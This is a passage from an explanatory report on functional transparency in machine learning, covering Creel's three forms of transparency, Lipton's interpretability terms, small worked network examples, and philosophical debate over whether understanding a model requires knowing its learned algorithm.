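# Functional transparency and human understanding of machine learning systems

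## What functional transparency means

A computer system is functionally transparent when people can know which algorithm it carries out. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, such as long division. The question seldom comes up with software written by hand, because the programmer chose the procedure and wrote it down. In machine learning, by contrast, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The engineers who ran it can print all of those numbers and still be unable to state the procedure they encode.

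This sense of the term comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Creel wanted a vocabulary for people who depend on programs they cannot follow, whether to explain a scientific result or to catch an error in it. Other writers use the term differently, and part of the disagreement over whether neural networks are "transparent" is about what the word means.

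### How training produces weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold (Fleisher 2022, *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*). The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, usually with one unit for each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with at least two of them counts as deep.

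A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w times its input x, and in all the training examples the correct answer y is three times the input. If w starts at 1, then for x = 2 the model outputs 2 when the correct answer is 6, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x = −16, which is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w. This raises w to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Another step raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it gradually closer to 3.

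In this example, the learning algorithm is "move the weight against the slope of the error" and the learned algorithm is "multiply by three". A person could know the learning algorithm perfectly, and have written the code for it, without knowing anything about the learned one. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes this distinction for deep networks. The trained network is opaque, even though the training process is well understood. Training minimises a loss by repeatedly updating the weights, and students in a first course often program the update procedure themselves (backpropagation, which works out the slope for every weight).

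Creel applies "functional transparency" to both the learning algorithm and the learned algorithm, and invites others to subdivide the concept. Disputes about neural networks are nearly always about the learned algorithm, so from here on the term means knowledge of that algorithm.

Some algorithms learned in training are easy to know. A model with a single weight can learn to multiply by three, and anyone can read that algorithm off the weight. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) therefore goes too far in holding that nobody can know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. The paper does grant that the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every operation in it has an exact definition. Creel claims only that a program produced by machine learning *may* fail to be functionally transparent. Her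 example is genetic programming, in which a computer makes many small programs compete at a task, then swaps and mutates pieces of the winners over many rounds. The resulting program is often long and unintuitive, and people may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. The definition of functional transparency does not explain what makes a trained model end up this way.

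### Creel's three forms

Besides functional transparency, Creel distinguishes two other forms. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. In a neural network, where the code is little more than a long series of multiplications and additions, the structure that matters is the units and the weights between them. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, suggests what a person would ask for: pseudocode or a mathematical description for functional transparency, documented source code for structural transparency, and the logs of a particular run for run transparency.

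Run transparency is easy to overlook. Creel's example is a balloon-borne telescope that measures the cosmic microwave background. Cosmic rays flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data, a fault that would be hard to find from the algorithm and code alone. Input data can cause similar problems. Scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend often count prior arrests, and those data are biased where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

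The scheme draws partly on David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which separated three levels for understanding an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Creel notes that functional transparency resembles Marr's second level and run transparency his third. That leaves structural transparency and Marr's first level without counterparts, so Kearns overstates the similarity in writing that the three forms mirror Marr's levels.

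The phrase "people can know" also leaves open which people are meant. Creel sets aside opacity that comes from trade secrets or a user's lack of training, and considers only opacity that remains even for skilled and knowledgeable people. Greif examines the question further in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Under the most-cited definition, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque *to* a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants from the system, so the same network can be opaque to one expert and not to another.

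Creel's boldest claim is that a system can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. It is easy to accept that someone can know a program's algorithm without knowing its code. Many different programs can carry out the same algorithm, so someone may know that a program sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours without having seen a line of its code. Creel's own examples are less clear. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison revealed coding errors that the field had not known about. The scientists knew the algorithm the packages were *supposed* to carry out, but a coding error can change the procedure, so it is doubtful that they knew the one the packages did carry out. Creel makes much the same observation about large climate models, which may seem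 to have a tidy high-level algorithm even though kludges, the unprincipled patches that keep them working, have altered it.

The other direction, structural transparency without functional transparency, is the one that matters for neural networks, but the definition of structural transparency is ambiguous. Creel defines it as a grasp of how the code brings about the program's result. If that means seeing how the parts add up to the algorithm, nobody can have it without knowing the algorithm. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* reasons this way, inferring that trained networks are structurally opaque because they are algorithmically opaque. But Creel also observes that a person with the weights of a smaller network could trace every unit's response to a new image, and counts this as a sense of knowing how the code realises the algorithm. On this weaker reading, which requires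 knowing only the parts and their connections, structural transparency without functional transparency is possible and common. The weaker reading fits the situation of people who study networks, since they start with a complete list of weights.

Kearns has a milder doubt, that in some settings the source code does give an acceptable description of the algorithm. This is compatible with Creel's position, since Creel denies only that gaining one form of transparency necessarily brings another, and accepts that it sometimes does.

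Creel also requires rather little for something to count as an increase in transparency. LIME is a post-hoc explanation method, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model's behaviour after training. It fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case, and its output might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the basis for a diagnosis of flu. Creel calls this a type of functional transparency, though she concedes that the original system never builds such a linear model. She defines functional transparency as knowing *which* algorithm the program carries out, and LIME's list seems to fall short of this because it describes what a different algorithm does for cases close to one patient's. It is safer to treat such lists as evidence about the learned algorithm than as knowledge of it.

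### An example small enough to check

Suppose a decision tree, which is a chain of if-then tests, labels four objects: a red cylinder, a red box, a blue cylinder and a blue box. If the object is red, the tree labels a cylinder 1 and a box 0. If the object is blue, it labels a cylinder 0 and a box 1.

Now write r = 1 for red and r = 0 for blue, c = 1 for a cylinder and c = 0 for a box, and consider the network

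1 − ReLU(r + c) + 2 ReLU(r + c − 1).

ReLU is a common choice for the working of a unit. It leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. The network has two hidden units, one for each ReLU, and it gives the same labels as the tree:

| Object | r | c | ReLU(r + c) | ReLU(r + c − 1) | Network's output | Tree's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 |
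| Red box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

The network needs hidden units because no perceptron can produce these labels. The perceptron, which Creel uses as her simplest case, is a very early network with no hidden layer. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is over a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The blue box must get 1, so 0 is greater than t. The red box and the blue cylinder must get 0, so neither a nor b is greater than t, and a + b is at most 2t. Since t is negative, 2t is less than t, so a + b is below the threshold and the red cylinder gets 0, when it should get 1.

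Nine numbers specify the network: four weights into the hidden units, two weights out of them, and three constants (0, −1 and 1). Anybody who has them can calculate the output for any input, including values that stand for no object in the set, such as r = c = 0.5, where the output is 0. A rule such as "the label is 1 when red goes with cylinder or blue with box" is not obvious from the numbers. To find it, a reader has to work out the four cases and notice the pattern, or do a little algebra. The sum r + c counts how many of two features, redness and being a cylinder, the object has. For any count from 0 upwards, the formula equals the distance between the count and 1, so the network's algorithm is to count the features and give 0 if there is exactly one.

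Some facts are obvious from the rule but have to be calculated from the weights. Changing an object from one colour to the other always flips its label, as does replacing a box with a cylinder, and doing both leaves the label unchanged. The rule doesn't cover r = c = 0.5, however, so the weights are more useful for that input.

A different network, 1 − ReLU(r − c) − ReLU(c − r), also matches the tree on all four objects. It compares colour with shape instead of counting, and at r = c = 0.5 it outputs 1, while the counting network outputs 0. Greif discusses this as multiple realisability, meaning that different sets of elementary operations can do the same higher-level job. Strictly speaking, a person who knows only that the label is 1 when r equals c knows the *function*, the pairing of inputs with outputs, which belongs to Marr's first level. Knowing the algorithm means knowing whether the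 system counts, compares, or tests colour and then shape. Creel's "high-level rules" could cover either. The distinction matters little for the four possible inputs, but it becomes apparent for inputs outside those four.

### Neighbouring terms

Computer scientists more often use terms from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The counting network easily meets this definition. Lipton points out that simulatability might refer to the size of the whole model or to the amount of computation needed for one prediction. These can differ, since a decision tree can have an enormous number of branches but only a short path for any one input. He also argues that no type of model is inherently simulatable, because a deep enough tree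 or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Creel objects that tracing a single input to its output cannot make a whole model transparent. A very complicated program might still have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately ends in an error message. She allows that Lipton may have meant every path, but argues that in that case a person would need a map of the parts and their relations, which is structural transparency.

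Decomposability, the next of Lipton's terms, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. In the counting network, one hidden unit computes r + c, the number of features present, and the other responds only to red cylinders, but the output weights of −1 and 2 are harder to put into words. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too much, even in simple models. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Creel treats decomposability, too, as part of structural transparency.

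Lipton's remaining term, algorithmic transparency, causes the most confusion because it concerns the *learning* algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge on a unique solution. There was no such guarantee for deep learning, so Lipton concluded that it lacks algorithmic transparency. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* describes the training of deep networks as algorithmically transparent, but this doesn't contradict Lipton because it refers to knowing every step of the training procedure, which is possible without any guarantee about where the training will lead.

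Later authors applied the term "algorithmic transparency" to the trained model. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Their example is a model that finds the most similar case in its data and copies that case's label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton and an earlier taxonomy for its terms, but calls a model algorithmically transparent if its mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This wording is close to Creel's functional transparency, but the test is much too permissive, since anyone with a neural network's weights can inspect its mathematics. Unlike Creel's forms of transparency, the terms in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) are nested, so every simulatable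 model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) uses "functional transparency" in a second, broader sense. Walmsley contrasts it with "outward" transparency, which is honesty about why a company built a system, what the system can do, and whether a customer is talking to a machine. Functional transparency covers everything about the system's inner workings, either in general (type transparency) or in a particular case (token transparency). His example is COMPAS, a program whose risk scores several American states have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. A prisoner may ask how the program generally weighs the answers to its 137 questions, which is a request for type transparency, or why it gave him a score of 80%, which is a request for token transparency. Somebody who knows the general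 weighting and the prisoner's answers can explain his score, but somebody can also know that a few very high answers drove one score without knowing the general weighting. Creel's functional transparency is nearest to Walmsley's type version, but his category also includes much of what she would call structural or run transparency. What follows uses Creel's narrower sense.

### Understanding, and what it might depend on

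Fleisher defines a transparent system as one that the relevant people can understand: its developers, those who deploy it and, above all, those affected by its decisions. This definition usefully identifies the purpose of transparency, but it also stipulates that transparency and understanding go together, which is disputed. Keeping that question open requires a definition of understanding that does not mention algorithms.

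In this report, understanding a model therefore means being able to predict its outputs on new inputs, say how a change would alter them, and foresee where it will fail. Researchers can test all three abilities without asking how the person thinks about the model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested something like the first two in a survey that gave people mathematical formulas and multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves within an interval. The researchers used the answers to measure simulatability and decomposability, so Lipton's terms are close to the first two abilities when measured this way.

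Foreseeing a model's failures differs from predicting its outputs, because failure depends on what the model is for. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A person who knew that the model lowers its estimate for asthma could predict its outputs and how they would change if asthma were removed from a patient's record. To see that the model would do harm if a hospital used it to decide who needs urgent care, that person would also have to know about the more aggressive treatment, which is not part of the model's algorithm.

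Claims that understanding "requires" or "comes from" transparency often conflate necessity and sufficiency. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs when the condition holds. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, a claim that a single three-sided square would refute. It is not sufficient, because an oblong also has four sides. A condition can be only necessary, only sufficient, both, or neither, so evidence about one relation doesn't settle the other.

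If functional transparency is necessary for understanding, nobody can have the three abilities for a system whose algorithm people cannot know. A person who predicts such a system well, knows what would change its outputs and anticipates its mistakes would be a counterexample. Creel's definition requires only that it be *possible* to know the algorithm, so a system can meet it before anyone has examined or understood the system. Sufficiency should therefore be tested on people who do know the algorithm, and a counterexample would be someone who can state the rules correctly but cannot say what the system will do next. The abilities come in degrees, and a person can have one without the others, so whether functional transparency is necessary or sufficient may differ between predicting outputs and anticipating mistakes.

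## Whether understanding requires transparency

Philosophers were arguing about opaque computation before deep learning became common, and their first examples were computer simulations. A climate simulation performs too many operations for anyone to follow, yet scientists rely on the results. The arguments that grew out of such cases concern two kinds of understanding. A person may want to understand the model itself, for example to predict its outputs or foresee its failures, or may want to use the model to understand something else, such as the climate. An argument about whether one kind requires transparency may not settle whether the other does, and the best-known argument against the need for transparency concerns only the second kind.

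### Humphreys on doing without transparency

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) points out that since the 1940s, computers have let scientists automate the steps between a theory and its application so thoroughly that some of them are inaccessible to people. People now have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. He considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque to people.

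Slowing the computation down would not do much to help people understand it. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It is hard to see how someone reading the mountain of tape it produced would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence. Creel makes a similar point about tracing a program line by line. For a long program this could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished would still have to work out how the steps combine.

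In a 2004 book that Creel quotes, Humphreys advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where nobody can remove the opacity. He wrote that they should instead improve their models by trial and error and treat the connection between the equations and their solutions as a black box.

This advice applies only where the opacity is permanent, and Humphreys allows that new mathematics could end it in some cases. If someone found functions that solved a simulation's equations on paper, the route from the model to its application would no longer be opaque. The advice is also about getting good results, which is possible without understanding. A forecaster can adjust a weather model until it matches past weather without knowing how it would behave in a warmer climate. Humphreys describes how science can carry on without understanding a computation, but transparency could still be necessary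 for understanding it.

Philosophers also disagree about when opacity is permanent. Humphreys ties it to the limits of the person who wants to know. Alvarado (2021) replies in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from such limits, in which case more skilful experts would not remove it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. If so, a rule about when to abandon transparency is of little use for a system people already partly know.

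*Opacity thought through* instead defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This may well be what scientists care about, but like Fleisher's definition of transparency, it makes the link between transparency and understanding true by definition. We can't use it to determine whether someone who doesn't know a network's algorithm might still predict its outputs.

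### What Creel thinks transparency is for

Creel considers it premature to give up on transparency. She observes that scientists, engineers and the public all ask for it, and gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider. Its detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and the physicists keep about 100 of them. When they considered using deep learning to help choose which to keep, some called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check and understand the algorithm that discards the rest. People can want transparency without needing it, so her case depends more on her arguments that they are right to want it.

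One of these is about mechanistic explanation, which accounts for something by identifying its parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the result, as when someone explains a clock by its gears. Inputs and outputs alone do not reveal the parts, so a completely opaque system permits no mechanistic explanation. That seems right, but the argument is limited, because Creel claims only that some leading accounts of explanation have this requirement, and because knowledge of the parts and their causal relations is closer to structural transparency than to knowledge of the algorithm.

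People can also predict something without a mechanistic explanation of it. The economist Ray Fair's model of American elections implies that the party in power will win again if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but Creel reports that later writers did not accept it as a satisfying theory without an account of the processes behind it. Someone can therefore have some of the three abilities that make up understanding without the others. The correlation is enough to predict an ordinary election, but predicting which election will break the pattern requires some idea of why it holds.

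Creel's other argument is about errors. Often the only way to get a result is to run the computation, so people have no independent answer to compare it with and have to check the process itself. One of her own examples only partly supports this. When the Dark Energy Survey's two software packages gave different results, the scientists could tell that something was wrong without knowing what either package was doing inside. They needed transparency afterwards, when they had to examine details such as the accuracy of numerical integration to bring the packages into agreement. The comparison also depended on having two programs that ought to agree, whereas two neural networks trained for the same job may disagree without either containing a bug.

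Creel's example from image recognition is better. Google researchers wanted to find out which features a network used to label a picture "dumbbell". Creel says they started with an image of random noise, made small changes, and repeatedly kept the version that the network rated as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed forearms attached to the weights. She thinks the engineers probably would not have learned this from the network's record of successful labels. Somebody who knows about the arms can foresee that the network might fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. A tester who knew nothing about the algorithm could also have found the problem by trying such photographs, but would have needed a reason to try them.

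LIME also works by trying out inputs. It alters a case in small ways, records how the output changes, and fits its linear formula to the results. The network from the example of coloured shapes, which gives 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 to the other two objects, is small enough to show what the formula can and cannot convey. Suppose that a simplified LIME looks only at objects one change away from the case in question. Around the blue box (r = 0, c = 0), changing either the colour or the shape lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the fitted formula is

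1 − r − c,

and redness appears to count against the label. Around the red cylinder (r = 1, c = 1) the formula is

r + c − 1,

and redness appears to count in its favour. Each formula is exactly right about its own object and the two neighbouring ones. For the opposite object, each gives −1 when the network gives 1.

Creel still counts this as functional transparency because it gives access to the part of the algorithm that matters for one decision, in terms a doctor can use. A trace of the original system would be useless to the doctor, who would have to look through hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. The short list may also expose a strange correlation, as in Creel's example of a system that relies on toe injuries to predict myopia.

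How much this supports the need for transparency depends on what counts as transparency. If a pattern that LIME finds by trying out inputs counts, then so does practically anything a careful tester learns about a system, and the claim that understanding requires transparency becomes almost trivial. If such patterns do not count, then people using LIME catch errors without transparency. The stricter reading makes the claim worth arguing about, and on that reading Creel's examples show that transparency is very useful for finding and repairing errors, but not that it is necessary.

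### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes the most developed case that understanding does not require transparency. She asks how well people must understand a model to understand the phenomenon it models. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

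She begins with a clearly transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest free square. The moves continue until every coin meets the condition for staying put. A coin with eight neighbours stays when five are of the other type (62.5%) and moves when six are (75%). The board ends up segregated even though the rule allows coins to stay where their type is in the minority.

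Schelling's model explains how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences. It did not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers had evidence, some twenty years later, that such preferences affect where people move. If all real segregation had come from institutional racism, the model would have explained none of it, however well people understood its rule. The explanation does not depend on whether the model runs on a computer or a checkerboard, or on the order in which the coins move. Sullivan calls ignorance of such details an implementation black box and holds that it is often harmless.

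She then compares three deep networks she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts which of 78 medical conditions a person will develop. One of its makers said that they can build such models but don't know how they work. The second network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women.

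According to Sullivan, the three models differ greatly in how much they help people understand. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the melanoma network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient falls between the other two. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy, and its makers suspected that this was due to the frequency of routine screening. This suggests that its predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The researchers who built the face network took it as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other evidence speaks against the theory. Since all three models are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes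 that the difference in understanding comes from the evidence linking each model to what it predicts.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity never varies. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing a transparent network with an opaque one, with equally good evidence behind both. Moreover, the link is difficult to establish without knowing something about the model. General evidence that moles reveal cancer makes it plausible that a network could use their appearance, but this network might rely on something else in the photographs.

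Sullivan is aware of this. In the same paper she discusses saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the output, and thinks that such methods tell people enough about a network's high-level workings. She also concedes that understanding is very limited if people know only a system's inputs and outputs. In a later chapter, *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), she writes that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on and the external support for them. Knowing those features is at least part of functional transparency. Her argument is therefore mainly against the need for structural transparency, and it doesn't remove the need for some knowledge of the algorithm. She also says that implementation black boxes can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works.

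The chapter also gives more detail about the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The most accurate model in that project was an opaque neural network. Researchers found the asthma pattern in a more interpretable, rule-based model trained on the same data, and inferred that the network had probably learned it too. They never put the network into practice, and as far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied an explanation method to it.

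This looks like a counterexample to the claim that foreseeing failure requires functional transparency. The researchers anticipated a serious mistake by a network whose algorithm they did not know. They studied its training data through another model and reached a probable conclusion. The project had also written down its assumption that a patient with a low risk of dying in hospital would have a low risk at home. Sullivan notes that an astute reader might have seen the danger from that statement alone, knowing that some patients were at risk because hospital treatment had saved people like them. But the researchers needed a model that people could read to identify patients with asthma as one such group.

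### Approximate models and other minds

Another argument against necessity comes from Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Páez accepts that people must have some account of a model's inner workings but denies that all of it has to be true. Philosophers of science have traditionally held that explanations must be true. Páez thinks that true explanations of a deep network's decisions are out of reach, and proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead, which tolerates some falsehood.

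Páez's simplest example is a subway map. It misstates the distances between stations and the location of the tunnels, and passengers understand the network better because of it. Similarly, an engineer may understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough" for a purpose. For machine learning, Páez recommends interpretative models, which are simpler models, often decision trees or linear formulas, that approximate an opaque one. He requires them to be as faithful to the original as possible, with full disclosure of where they fail.

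His reason for thinking truth unattainable is not very convincing. He points to the randomness in how engineers train networks and to the millions of interdependent values inside them. But an ordinary image classifier has fixed weights after training, and the complete calculation for a given photograph is a true account of how the output came about. That account is too long and detailed for anyone to learn much from it. This is still a good reason to use approximations, and his conclusion does not need the stronger claim that truth is unattainable.

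An approximate explanation must come with a clear statement of its limits. Suppose that a decision tree agrees with a network on 950 of 1,000 patients. A doctor who uses the tree to predict the network's output will be right 95% of the time. But if 40 of the 50 disagreements fall among 80 patients with a rare condition, the tree will mispredict the network's output for half of that group, and the overall figure does not show this.

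The subway map also differs from many interpretative models in that its central parts correspond to things in the real subway. Páez himself says that the map must have the right lines, stations and intersections. When a tree is built to imitate a neural network's outputs, its branches need not correspond to anything inside the network. The tree for the four coloured shapes tests the colour and then the shape, while the network counts features. The tree correctly predicts the network's output for all four objects but is a poor guide to how the network works. An approximation can therefore provide one of the three abilities without being even roughly true of the algorithm.

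Páez distinguishes grasping how a system's parts depend on each other from functional understanding, which concerns purposes and the relation between inputs and outputs. His use of "functional" is unrelated to Creel's "functional transparency". An alarm clock rings because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner set it for seven. Someone who knows only the second fact has functional understanding. Páez thinks that researchers who settle for this with machine learning have partly given up on explaining why a model does what it does. A model that was accurate in the past may still fail when new data no longer follow the old patterns.

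Páez goes further and denies that changing a model's inputs to see what happens supports genuine reasoning about what would happen under other conditions. He says it gives only generalisations from a small sample. A network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2 to the power of 784 possible inputs, or about 10 to the power of 236, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction. This is a real difficulty, but Páez applies a stricter standard here than earlier in the paper, where he describes adjusting a lever or an input and watching the effects as a way of beginning to understand a system. A small sample can also be enough if the system behaves regularly, though whether a trained network does is an empirical question.

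People rely on something like functional understanding of each other. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) does not claim that opacity in Humphreys's sense is unique to AI. Human minds are often opaque to each other and to themselves, and many brain processes are inaccessible to us even though we can track their inputs and outputs. Yet people often know how a friend will react to bad news, what would change the reaction, and which situations the friend handles badly. If that counts as understanding, people can understand a friend without knowing the algorithm of the friend's brain.

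The comparison between friends and machines has limits. People can use their own minds as models of their friends' minds because they have similar bodies, needs and concepts, but they can't do this with a network that learned from pixels or hospital records. Someone who thinks understanding requires transparency may also reply that functional transparency requires only that people *can* know the algorithm, and that scientists could one day discover how brains work. Friends do show that a person can understand a system without *actually* knowing its algorithm, and whether this is possible matters more in practice to anyone dealing with a network today.

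### Whether transparency is enough

Most people who work on explaining AI would like their models to be transparent, and it is tempting to suppose that once a model is transparent the work is over. Sokol and Vogt (2023) reject this in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. (A model is interpretable "ante hoc" if people can supposedly understand it as built, without a separate explanation afterwards.) In their view transparency is necessary for comprehending a model, but not sufficient. They adopt a formula from an earlier paper by Sokol and Flach:

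Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

The notation comes from mathematics, but it does not describe a calculation. The vertical bar means "given", as it does in probability. Transparency supplies information about the model. Context is the situation in which people use the model and what they already know. Reasoning is whatever a person or a program does with the information in that context to reach understanding. This reasoning can be procedural, when people work only with what the system gives them, or creative, when they need outside knowledge and ingenuity.

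Sokol and Vogt do little to defend their claim that transparency is a prerequisite for understanding how a model operates. They accept that some methods give truthful information without examining the model's internals. One such method varies a single feature of a case and plots the response, and another finds a small change that would have altered the decision. Both are directly relevant to predicting how a change would affect the output. Sokol and Vogt object that such information is partial and doesn't generalise to other cases, unless people have enough explanations and a suitable way of reasoning about them.

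The claim that transparency is not sufficient for understanding has better support. A large decision tree is transparent, since anyone can read its tests, but Sokol and Vogt point out that it is no longer interpretable as a whole. A tree in which every path has 20 yes-or-no tests has 2^20, or 1,048,576, endpoints. Reading them all at one per second would take about twelve days without a break.

A reader can still understand parts of the tree. They can predict the output for one person by following 20 tests. The effect of a change is also easy to find, especially where two endpoints differ only in the last test. If that test is whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year, and one endpoint approves a loan while the other refuses it, the tree shows what change in income would have reversed the refusal. A program can extract such statements, and they are true of the model because they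 come from its structure. Even with every rule available, it is difficult to answer general questions, such as whether the tree treats older applicants worse or which group it is most likely to get wrong.

Sokol and Vogt's other example is a sparse linear model trained on embeddings. A sparse linear model adds up only a few weighted quantities, and an embedding is a list of numbers that another program, typically a neural network, computes from a photograph or a piece of text. Suppose the model's score is 2 times the 17th number minus the 203rd. This formula is very simple, but if nobody can say what either number stands for, a person looking at a photograph cannot predict the score. Sokol and Vogt doubt that any amount of reasoning would help.

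Whether this model is a counterexample to sufficiency depends on what counts as the system's input. If the input is the embedding, people know the algorithm and can work out the score mentally. If the input is the photograph, the system includes the network that computes the embedding. That network's algorithm is unknown, so the system as a whole is not functionally transparent.

Creel also argues that the factors behind a machine's output differ in kind from what people give as reasons. Even when all the information used in a classification is available, she says, it explains little to us because of its kind and scale. This could mean that people might know the algorithm and still not understand it. But Creel treats it as a source of opacity that nobody can eliminate, which implies that people never fully had transparency. The large tree can be read in the same two ways, because her definition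 refers to *high-level* rules and a million endpoints are not high-level. Transparency is plainly insufficient for understanding if "knowing the algorithm" means having a complete statement of it, but it comes much closer to being sufficient if the phrase means grasping the rules in familiar and manageable terms.

Schelling's checkerboard is a harder case for the more demanding reading. Its rule fits into one sentence and uses only familiar ideas, but Sullivan observes that the person who sets it up does not know the resulting pattern beforehand. Humphreys describes this as common in simulations of many interacting agents, where large-scale features appear only when someone runs the program. People can predict the board by carrying out the whole procedure. After watching several runs, they can also predict that it will end up segregated, but they have learned this from its behaviour. In a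 footnote, Creel mentions the more extreme possibility of programs whose output nobody can predict without completing the computation. Knowing an algorithm, even a short and clear one, therefore does not guarantee a quick way to predict what it will do.

### Seeing, knowing and governing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) criticises a tendency to equate seeing a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. It asks whether anyone can really open a black box and, if so, whether that would be enough. It presents ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and sketches a form of accountability designed with them in mind.

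The large tree shows that people can see all of a model without understanding it. Understanding a system also does not settle how it should be governed, as a comparison by Sullivan helps to explain. Critics have charged that the COMPAS program's risk scores for prisoners draw on features such as zip code. Sullivan imagines a medical program that also uses zip code, to estimate the risk of a cancer linked to a polluted site. A doctor who selects a patient for a trial on this basis has given a reasonable explanation, but a judge who denies parole because of the crime rate in the prisoner's neighbourhood has not, since the prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. More transparency would not answer this objection, because he may already understand the score fully and dispute only its relevance.

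All of these arguments rest on the assumption that there is a single algorithm to be transparent about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question a similar assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's learned algorithm from its internal parts, and its practitioners often speak as if there were one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, by contrast, may study an organ, its cells or the molecules in those cells, and none of these levels is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues propose judging a description of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also want researchers to make more use of behaviour as evidence about mechanisms, especially unexpected behaviour in unusual cases.

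If they are right, a person might need one description to predict a network's outputs and another to foresee its failures, and the question of whether the network is functionally transparent would have no definite answer unless it specified a purpose. Even so, not every description that fits the familiar cases is acceptable. For example, the counting rule and the comparing rule for the coloured shapes can disagree about inputs other than the four objects, so they are not two levels of description of the same thing. Someone who chose the wrong rule would find out only on encountering an input where the two rules disagree.

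## Which properties of a trained model make it opaque

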